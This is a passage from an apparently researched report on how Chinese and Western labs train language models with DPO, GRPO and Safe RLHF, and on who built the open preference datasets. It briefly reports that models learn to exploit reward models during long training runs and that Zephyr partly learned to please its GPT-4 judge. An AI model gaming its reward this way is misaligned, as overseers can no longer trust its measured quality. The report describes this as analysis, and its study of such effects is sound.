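Alibaba's answer was to change the optimizer, the part of the software that turns each batch's gradients into new parameter values. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) proposed combining every DPO update with the changes that supervised fine-tuning had made to the base model, which steers the update towards directions that had already proved useful. The experiments used UltraFeedback, with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models and Meta's Llama 3. A run took about three hours on 64 Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly 190 chip-hours, which many university groups could afford.

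According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the team first fine-tuned Qwen2 on more than 500,000 examples and then trained it with DPO in two stages. The offline stage used a prepared set of preference pairs. In the online stage, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and the team trained the current model on that pair before sampling again.

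The online stage brought back the reward model and the sampling that DPO had made unnecessary. Alibaba had the computing power for both and no longer needed to leave them out, which had been DPO's main advantage. It kept DPO's loss function, which still needs no value model. Sampling fresh answers also reduces the mismatch between the training pairs and the model's current behaviour.

Most of the preference data came from Alibaba's own models. Annotators ranked answers that Qwen models of various sizes had written. For mathematics, the team contrasted solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. For code, it ran the programs against test cases. For instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a length limit, a language model wrote a short program to check whether the answer complied.

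The team also made pairs using a list of principles to follow and to avoid, covering matters such as safety and values. A model wrote answers that either obeyed or broke them. The team took this idea from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Qwen2's loss therefore came from Stanford and one of its methods for making data came from Anthropic, but Alibaba chose the principles, and the answers and rankings came from people and models Alibaba used.

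#### Qwen2.5

For Qwen2.5, Alibaba kept DPO for the offline stage but replaced it with DeepSeek's GRPO in the online stage. It used DPO for mathematics, code, logical reasoning and instruction-following, where a correct answer may exist but is hard for a reward model to recognize. The supervised model answered new questions, and answers that passed automatic and human checks became the chosen responses, while those that failed became the rejected ones. The team trained for one pass over about 150,000 such pairs, again with the merging optimizer.

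The online stage then used GRPO with a reward model to improve qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The reward model's training data included the DPO pairs from the offline stage.

#### Qwen3

For its next generation of models, Alibaba used GRPO on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models first learned from examples to write long chains of reasoning. Alibaba then trained them with GRPO on just 3,995 of these problems. In 170 steps, the largest model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Another round of supervised fine-tuning taught the models to answer with or without visible reasoning, and a final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task.

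Alibaba trained its smaller models by distillation, though they might have been natural candidates for a method like DPO, which needs little computing power. It used distillation in the narrow technical sense, training each small model to match a large model's full probabilities. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage procedure and gave better results. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar plan for Alibaba's image-and-text models, with supervised fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning.

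### Chinese variants and their reception

Of the Chinese modifications, the merging optimizer has the clearest practical use, since Alibaba trained two generations of widely used models with it. University groups developed others. Tsinghua C3I's *Alignment* page lists Online DPO with Fast-Slow Chasing, in which two sets of added parameters learn at different speeds and compete, and Intuitive Fine-Tuning, which is meant to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training into a single process.

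The merging optimizer and Intuitive Fine-Tuning were two of many changes to DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2025) sorts the variants into four categories, according to whether they change the data, the learning framework, the constraint on the model or the properties of the trained model. Lambert's 2026 book names a dozen variants, but neither of these two. No Western model report has turned up that credits either one. This is weak evidence, because a developer can use an optimizer without mentioning it, but it suggests that Chinese changes to DPO had far less influence abroad than GRPO.

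Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, Western developers would have lost little by not having one of the variants, and the training pairs are the more important Chinese contribution to Western DPO.

### DPO since the reasoning models

In 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable problems became central to several prominent Chinese models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO alone, without supervised examples, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for R1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that R1 and Qwen3 were both trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, also started with examples of long reasoning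 and then used large-scale reinforcement learning, according to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025). Alibaba used its own method, GSPO, for Qwen3-Next, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

These outlines may omit a small DPO step, and other Chinese companies may have made different choices. But the outlines show that DPO no longer had the role in the main recipe that it had in Qwen2.

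In the West, the open models with the best-documented recipes kept a stage of training on preference pairs with DPO or a close relative: Tülu 3 in late 2024, then SmolLM 3 from Hugging Face and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute in 2025. Lambert still recommends this approach as the starting point for most practitioners, though he expects more investment in reinforcement learning as labs build the infrastructure for reasoning models.

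Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both Western models, were trained with DPO on answers from Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba had itself learned the method from a Stanford paper. Both Western teams took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This choice was based on delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the answers. Lambert says the two teams arrived at the pairing independently.

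DPO also remains useful where reinforcement learning would be too expensive. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Microsoft's Phi-4 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, each with 14 billion parameters, on pairs of their own forecasts ranked by how closely they matched what later happened. Eight Nvidia H100 chips were enough because the researchers compressed each model and trained only a small set of added parameters.

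*OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to research agents, which search for information over many steps and are therefore expensive to train with live reinforcement learning. A language model scored several finished attempts at each task. The researchers then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, collecting about 21,000 pairs in total. The Chinese political-compliance project CHILLGuard also uses DPO. Controlling what a model may say about politics is another narrow job for which a developer can prepare pairs in advance.

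## Who built the open preference datasets?

DPO and RLHF both need preference pairs, and in 2023 few university groups could pay enough raters to make their own, so many used datasets that others had released. Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022. In 2023, a team led from Tsinghua University released UltraFeedback, and a Peking University team released BeaverTails. The Peking team added PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024. All three Beijing datasets drew on American models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every answer in UltraFeedback, and models derived from Meta's Llama wrote every answer in the two Peking University datasets.

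### HH-RLHF

HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers compared answers separately for each quality. Anthropic also released its red-team data, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful answers out of a model. The licence lets anyone use all of this data, even commercially.

Chinese groups used different parts of the release. Fudan, the OpenRLHF developers and a Tsinghua group all used the judgments of Anthropic's raters. The Tsinghua group used only the helpfulness comparisons, as part of the training data for a reward model. The Peking team took only the red-team questions for its dataset, collected new answers and hired its own raters.

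### UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wanted more preference data than human raters could supply cheaply. They had a language model do the rating, a method known as AI feedback, and they credit the idea to Anthropic's Constitutional AI among others. All twelve authors list a Chinese institution and one also lists the University of Illinois, so the work is mixed but Chinese-led.

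They took their prompts from six public collections:

- 20,000 from ShareGPT, where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT;
- 10,000 from UltraChat, an earlier Tsinghua dataset of dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5;
- 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a model had rewritten to make them harder;
- the rest from FLAN, Google's large collection of language tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, two sets of questions that test truthfulness.

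The team checked the prompts for overlap with common tests, which left 63,967. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, and collected 255,864 answers in total. The pool contained GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, ten models built on Llama, and four other open models. Two of the Llama derivatives came from Tsinghua, but none of the 17 was built on a Chinese base model.

Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model family because a reward model could learn to judge answers by style instead of content if all answers in one style were good and all answers in another were bad. They also added a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty, to each system prompt to make the answers differ more.

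#### How GPT-4 scored the answers

GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four answers to a prompt together, using written criteria for every score, and had to explain its scores. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave the answer an overall mark. The scores yield about 340,000 preference pairs.

To test the data, the team trained reward models from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured how often they agreed with human raters on four American datasets. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time. Fudan's open reward model averaged 58.3 percent, while the Tsinghua model trained on UltraFeedback alone averaged 66.8 percent. A version also trained on three American datasets of human preferences, including Anthropic's, averaged 71.0 percent.

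The last gain is weak evidence of how well the model generalizes, because those three datasets also supplied three of the four tests. Neither version had trained on the questions in the fourth test, OpenAI's WebGPT, where the two scored 65.1 and 65.2 percent. This suggests that Tsinghua could have done without the American human ratings. It had no comparable substitute for GPT-4 in 2023, since it used GPT-4 for every score.

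### Zephyr

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models and datasets, used UltraFeedback within weeks of its release. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to turn Mistral 7B, a base model from the Paris company Mistral AI, into a good assistant without hiring any raters. Lambert was on the team.

The team first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on UltraChat's 1.47 million dialogues. The resulting model made capitalization mistakes and tended to begin its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

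The team then trained the model with DPO. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with the highest average score from GPT-4, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three, because always rejecting the worst one would have made the pairs too easy. A run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning, the model learned nothing useful from the preferences.

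| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (percent of wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28 |

MT-Bench covers eight areas and follows each prompt with a second question, while AlpacaEval counts how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. On these tests, Zephyr roughly matched Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size for which Meta had paid human raters. But GPT-4 judged both tests and had also scored the training pairs, so the results partly measure how well Zephyr had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Zephyr also beat Llama 2 Chat on TruthfulQA, but that score is hard to interpret because UltraFeedback draws prompts from the test. In mathematics and coding, Zephyr remained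 much weaker than the proprietary models.

Hugging Face built Zephyr using a dataset from Tsinghua University in China, labels from the American model GPT-4, an American algorithm and a French base model. Tsinghua did substantial work in choosing the prompts, assembling the pool of models and writing the scoring criteria. Hugging Face could have queried GPT-4 itself, so Tsinghua's dataset mainly saved it time and money.

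The Allen Institute for AI soon followed, training Tülu 2 DPO 70B on UltraFeedback. For Tülu 3 in late 2024, it adapted UltraFeedback's procedure to new prompts and newer models, with GPT-4o as the rater. Alibaba tested its merging optimizer on UltraFeedback, so a Chinese company was using an American model's judgements from a dataset that a Chinese university had published. Cui and colleagues name the models they queried, unlike developers who collect outputs covertly.

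### BeaverTails

UltraFeedback has no score for harmlessness, and Tunstall and colleagues left safety out of their work on Zephyr. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) centres on safety. The Peking University team released the dataset in July 2023, three months before UltraFeedback. Jiaming Ji also helped lead the alignment survey that Ball and Hackemann quote.

The team collected more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and from Safety-Prompts, a Tsinghua collection for testing Chinese models. They took only the opening question from each conversation. There is no known breakdown by source, but Ji and colleagues describe the questions as the careful work of Anthropic's researchers, which suggests that Anthropic supplied most of them. The larger release uses 16,851 prompts.

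The answers were generated by Stanford's Alpaca-7B, which was suitable because it had little safety training and would often answer harmful questions. The dataset contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, each labelled 3.34 times on average. The advertised figure of 333,963 labelled pairs counts each label separately.

More than 70 crowdworkers rated the answers in two stages. They first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, theft, privacy violation and child abuse. A dangerous question with a responsible answer counted as safe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine, for example, ranks high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. Raters agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only about 61 or 62 percent on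 either ranking.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that raters with similar cultural backgrounds may represent too narrow a range of human preferences, and they planned to recruit more widely through American freelancing platforms.

### Safe RLHF

The separate rankings feed the Beaver project's training method. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe it in full. The reward model is an ordinary one, but the cost model learns from the safe or unsafe labels as well as from the harmlessness rankings, with the loss

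$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_s)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_s\, C(y_s)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $y_h$ the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the safer one. Each $s$ is +1 if raters labelled that answer unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, which determines only differences between scores. The other two terms set a zero point by pushing the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes a limit on the cost meaningful. For example, if the cost model gives an answer a cost of 2, that answer's term adds 0.13 to the loss if the raters called it unsafe and 2.13 if they called it safe.

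#### The constraint

Dai and colleagues first wanted every possible answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they settled for a condition on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward for helpfulness, and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. Because the limit applies to the average cost, it can allow a harmful answer. For example, three answers with costs of −3, −3 and 4 average −0.67, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is 0, although the third answer is harmful. Setting $d$ to 1 would rule this combination out.

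To train under the constraint, the team turned it into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model can refuse a request, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −3, or give a harmful answer, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 2. Each choice is worth its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the refusal is worth 2.5 and the harmful answer 3, so training favours the harmful answer. This raises the average cost, and $\lambda$ rises with it. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.6, training favours the refusal. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, the refusal is worth 4 and the harmful answer 2. When the average cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again, and training puts more weight on helpfulness.

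#### Results

Dai and colleagues put their own copy of Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training, using new preference data each time and adding new red-team prompts from the second round on. Human raters flagged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers as harmful and 2.45 percent of the final model's. In direct human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, it would win about 89 percent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness.

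The drop in harmful answers is large partly because Alpaca gave so many to begin with. Many of the test prompts also came from the team's own harm categories and red-teaming, and each was a single question without a follow-up. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker using other methods.

The evidence for separating helpfulness from safety is stronger. Raters agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, but only 62 percent when they gave one combined verdict. The team also tried seven fixed weights for the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality by worsening the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

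BeaverTails includes a comparison with Anthropic's data. Models trained on each dataset competed against plain Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF on BeaverTails | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| PPO on Peking's data with one combined verdict | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| PPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Ji and colleagues cite the gap between the top and bottom rows as proof that their dataset improves on Anthropic's, but those rows differ in both data and method. In the lower two rows, which use a similar form of PPO, the two datasets perform almost equally well. The advantage apparently comes more from the separate verdicts and the constraint that Peking added than from better questions or answers.

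The Peking researchers credit PPO-Lagrangian, the training algorithm they used to apply the constraint, partly to a 2019 paper in which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, tested it on simulated robots. The Peking researchers believe they were the first to combine it with RLHF. Others have since worked on its weak points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the method but argues that it doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to respect the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new versions converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes keeping the model within the limits throughout training as well as at the end.

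### PKU-SafeRLHF

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shifted most prompt writing from people to models. The team, from Peking University and the Chinese company Infinigence-AI, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Stanford's Alpaca examples. The largest of these models, with 70 billion parameters, wrote 63.6 percent of the prompts. WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, another Llama derivative, wrote 14.0 percent. The team does not name a source for the other 22.4 percent. Three smaller Alpaca models, one for each generation of Llama, wrote all the answers.

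The dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Twenty-eight full-time annotators labelled them with help from GPT-4, because people working alone had been inconsistent even after long training. For each pair, GPT-4 suggested harm categories and a severity level, with reasons, and the annotators saw these suggestions when making the final decision. GPT-4 also checked a fifth of the finished labels before people checked a smaller sample. The labels are therefore human decisions influenced by an American model, though nobody has measured how much it changed them.

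In the team's own comparisons, models trained on the new data beat models trained on BeaverTails 81 to 90 percent of the time on helpfulness and 87 to 92 percent of the time on harmlessness. Both Peking datasets carry a licence that forbids commercial use, which limits them mainly to research.

### Politics among the harms

The Peking datasets also contain political judgements. BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics, which covers comments on the American president and the Chinese government. The team told raters to treat an answer as safe if it stays neutral and presents both sides, and as unsafe if it expresses a strong opinion. Many Western developers would give similar instructions. But the team's notes on violence and incitement list arson, street shootings, and encouraging users to take part in demonstrations.

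The first of PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 harm categories is endangering national security, which includes "subverting the government" and "splitting the country", offences also found in Chinese criminal law. The dataset rates discussing "private reactionary topics" as a minor harm and undermining the government's credibility as a moderate one. An unauthorized medium-sized protest, which falls under disrupting public order, is also a moderate harm. Ji and colleagues based the three severity levels on American film and television ratings, European video game ratings, American emergency planning and especially Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous AI capabilities. In one sample question about secession, written to show a model what a harmful prompt looks like, the user wants Texas to become independent.

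In another example, a user is disappointed with society and asks how to protest against the government or solve the problem at its root. One answer describes a secret organization that buys weapons and overthrows the state. The other recommends using fake accounts and misleading posts, then holding demonstrations. The team rates the second answer safer but still moderately harmful. A Western rater would also object to the fake accounts, so the rating can't be attributed to the team's attitude to protest alone. The written definitions are clearer evidence of that attitude.

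The effect of these labels on a model depends on how many items concern politics, and most of the categories cover ordinary crime and cruelty. At least one Chinese political-compliance project, VC-LLM, used Safe RLHF data.

### Origins side by side

| Dataset | Builders | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Anthropic, United States | crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | crowdworkers | Anthropic, Fudan, Tsinghua, OpenRLHF; Peking for the red-team questions |
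| UltraFeedback, 2023 | Tsinghua and partners, China, with one author also at an American university | 63,967 from six public collections | 255,864 from 17 models, none on a Chinese base | GPT-4 | Hugging Face, Allen Institute, Alibaba |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Peking University, China | 16,851 from Anthropic's red-team data and Tsinghua's Safety-Prompts | Alpaca-7B, on Meta's LLaMA | over 70 crowdworkers | Peking's Beaver project, other alignment researchers |
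| PKU-SafeRLHF, 2024 | Peking University and Infinigence-AI, China | 44,600, of which Llama-derived models wrote 77.6 percent | three Alpaca models on Llama 1, 2 and 3 | 28 annotators assisted by GPT-4 | Peking's own models, safety researchers |

### What has replaced them

By 2025 the best-documented Western recipes no longer used UltraFeedback as a finished dataset. Tülu 3 kept its procedure but replaced the data. Tsinghua had needed GPT-4 to score the answers in UltraFeedback, but Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 needed no judge because they paired answers from a large and a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

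The Peking team replaced BeaverTails with PKU-SafeRLHF. Researchers outside the team had used the older dataset along with the team's released models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), for example, took 10,000 items from BeaverTails and relabeled them with Peking's reward and cost models. *Suan* (2026), on safety training with DPO, still cites BeaverTails.

Researchers soon began using HH-RLHF less as a source of general preferences. UltraFeedback had answers three times as long and several scores for each, and later datasets for reward models were larger still. Skywork-Reward-V2, from the Chinese company Skywork, is one candidate to succeed HH-RLHF and combines human and AI curation on a large scale. *PoEM* (2026) cites it alongside PKU-SafeRLHF, for which no clear successor has turned up.

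## What did DeepSeek change with GRPO, and who uses it now?

GRPO is the clearest example of an alignment algorithm that spread from China to the West. DeepSeek published it in February 2024 as a way to run PPO with fewer computing resources, then used it to train the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Other Chinese companies and a laboratory in Singapore soon corrected several flaws in it. American and French developers have since trained models with GRPO, often with those corrections.

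### A group average instead of a value model

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove PPO's value model, which takes up memory and computation. It is also hard to train because it has to estimate each token's value from a single score for the finished answer.

GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead:

1. The language model writes a group of $G$ answers.
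2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in the answer gets that advantage, and PPO's clipped update raises or lowers the token's probability.
5. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model.

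If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training maximizes the average, over all the answers in a group and over many questions, of

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of that answer, and $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty at that token.

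Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer would get about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so a rare success or failure gets the advantage furthest from zero. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

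GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, and still trains on answers the model has just written. It drops the value model and no longer judges individual tokens. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour as strongly as the rest. Shao and colleagues also tried a version with a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. This version did better than one that scored only the result in their test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but DeepSeek didn't use step-by-step scores for R1.

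The KL penalty also works differently. PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the deductions add up over a long answer, which may discourage the model from writing one. GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the penalty directly into the training objective. The formula for it,

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1,$$

comes from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper.

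If each model has 7 billion parameters, PPO keeps 28 billion parameters in memory. GRPO keeps 21 billion if a reward model does the scoring and 14 billion if an automatic check does.

### What DeepSeekMath gained

DeepSeekMath is a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained mostly on mathematical web pages and then fine-tuned on worked solutions. For the GRPO stage, Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 English questions and sampled 64 answers to each. A program could have checked the results, but they scored the answers with a reward model trained on data from such checks. GRPO is therefore separate from training on checkable problems.

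GRPO raised the model's score from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder competition problems of MATH. It also raised the score on CMATH, a Chinese primary-school test, from 84.6 to 88.8 percent, although the GRPO stage used no Chinese questions. Clipping cannot have contributed to these gains, because the team updated the model only once per batch of answers, and the ratio $\rho$ is exactly 1 at the first update.

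Shao and colleagues sampled many answers to each test question before and after GRPO. After training, the most common answer was right more often, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. They concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding much fundamental ability. This limit matters less for training a model's behavior than for training it in mathematics, since a model that can already refuse a request only has to learn when to do so.

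DeepSeek later published a direct comparison of GRPO and PPO in the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when $\lambda$, a setting that controls how PPO calculates advantages from the value model's estimates, had its usual value of 0.95. With $\lambda$ at 1, PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less memory and tuning. If DeepSeek had kept GRPO secret, a laboratory with enough computing power could probably have got similar results from PPO.

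### Why a group average is enough

GRPO spread before anyone had a good explanation for why such a crude substitute for the value model works. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers one from classical statistics. The paper is a Chinese-British collaboration, with authors at Tsinghua University, the University of Science and Technology of China, the London School of Economics and the University of Birmingham.

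They show that GRPO's gradient, the direction in which it changes the model's parameters, is a U-statistic. This is an average of some function over all the pairs (or larger subsets) in a sample. Let $s_i$ be the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for one question is

$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

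Each pair of answers moves the model towards the one with the higher score and away from the other, in proportion to the difference between their scores. Four answers make six pairs, and if the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, only the three pairs that include the right answer contribute to the update. GRPO thus learns from comparisons between answers, much as a reward model does.

This formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the clipping and the KL penalty, which Zhou and colleagues cover in a supplement. They use it with a standard result about U-statistics to split the gradient's error into parts. The main part equals the error of an ideal algorithm that knows the model's true expected score on every question. The extra error from using a group average shrinks with the square of the group size. They measured both errors on 500 arithmetic questions with a small Qwen model. With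 groups of eight answers, the error was already close to the ideal algorithm's, and with groups of 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable.

#### How large should the group be?

With a fixed budget of $N$ answers per training step, a developer can put many questions in small groups or few questions in large ones. If $B$ is the number of questions, then $N = BG$. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The bound depends on $B$ and $G$ through

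$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\Big)$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the gradient varies between questions, while $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from variation between answers to the same question. The expression is smallest when $G = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. For example, if $c_1$ were 1 and $c_3$ were 1,024, the best group size would be 32, and the two terms that depend on $G$ would add up to 64, compared with 136 for groups of 8 or 128. Since $N$ does not appear in the formula for the best $G$, a developer could find the best group size in a cheap run and keep it for an expensive one with the same model and questions.

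The experiments support this only weakly. On GSM8K, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the earliest, but with only five runs per setting, most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 answers and 128 for a budget of 4,096, but each figure comes from a single run. Group size had little effect at the largest budget, where accuracy ranged only from 76.7 to 77.6 percent across sizes from 4 to 128. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.

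### R1 learned reasoning first and conduct last

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, V3. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the final result in separate marked sections. DeepSeek used no reward model because it had found that language models learn to exploit reward models during long training runs.

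Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the majority vote over 16 answers raised this to 86.7 percent. The answers grew longer during training as the model increasingly checked and revised its work.

Besides being hard to read, R1-Zero was much weaker at general tasks such as writing, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

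1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek took correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way and had people check the results.
2. GRPO with automatic rewards for correctness and format, plus a reward for reasoning in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to follow.
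3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a figure that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives. They combined the best solutions from the second stage with material on writing and other general tasks.
4. GRPO for another 1,700 steps, with automatic rewards for reasoning and, in the last 400 steps only, reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The reward models in the final stage are the part of DeepSeek's method closest to ordinary RLHF. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek's chat model V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and only pairs with a clear winner were kept. For the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. The helpfulness score covers only the final answer, while the safety score also covers the reasoning.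 DeepSeek limited training with these reward models to 400 steps because the model could otherwise learn to exploit them.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 (after stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (percent) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval, following instructions (percent) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
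| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers (percent) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, preferred answers (percent) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The final stage added less than two points in mathematics but 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard. Preference rewards probably explain the two larger gains, although the stage also included 1,300 steps without them, and the rise in the programming rating shows that reasoning was still improving. The ArenaHard gain also somewhat overstates the improvement, because V3 had judged the training pairs with a prompt in that test's format.

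DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as much better with a separate risk control system. Rewards for correct mathematics do not enforce content rules. A developer who wanted R1 to avoid a political subject could label answers about that subject as unsafe before training the safety model, without changing GRPO.

### The corrections

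R1's success led many teams to try GRPO, and several could not reproduce DeepSeek's results. ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published the most detailed diagnosis in March 2025, in *DAPO* (2025). The team's first GRPO run, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, reached only 30 percent on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. Their own changes, which they added one after another, brought the score to 50 percent:

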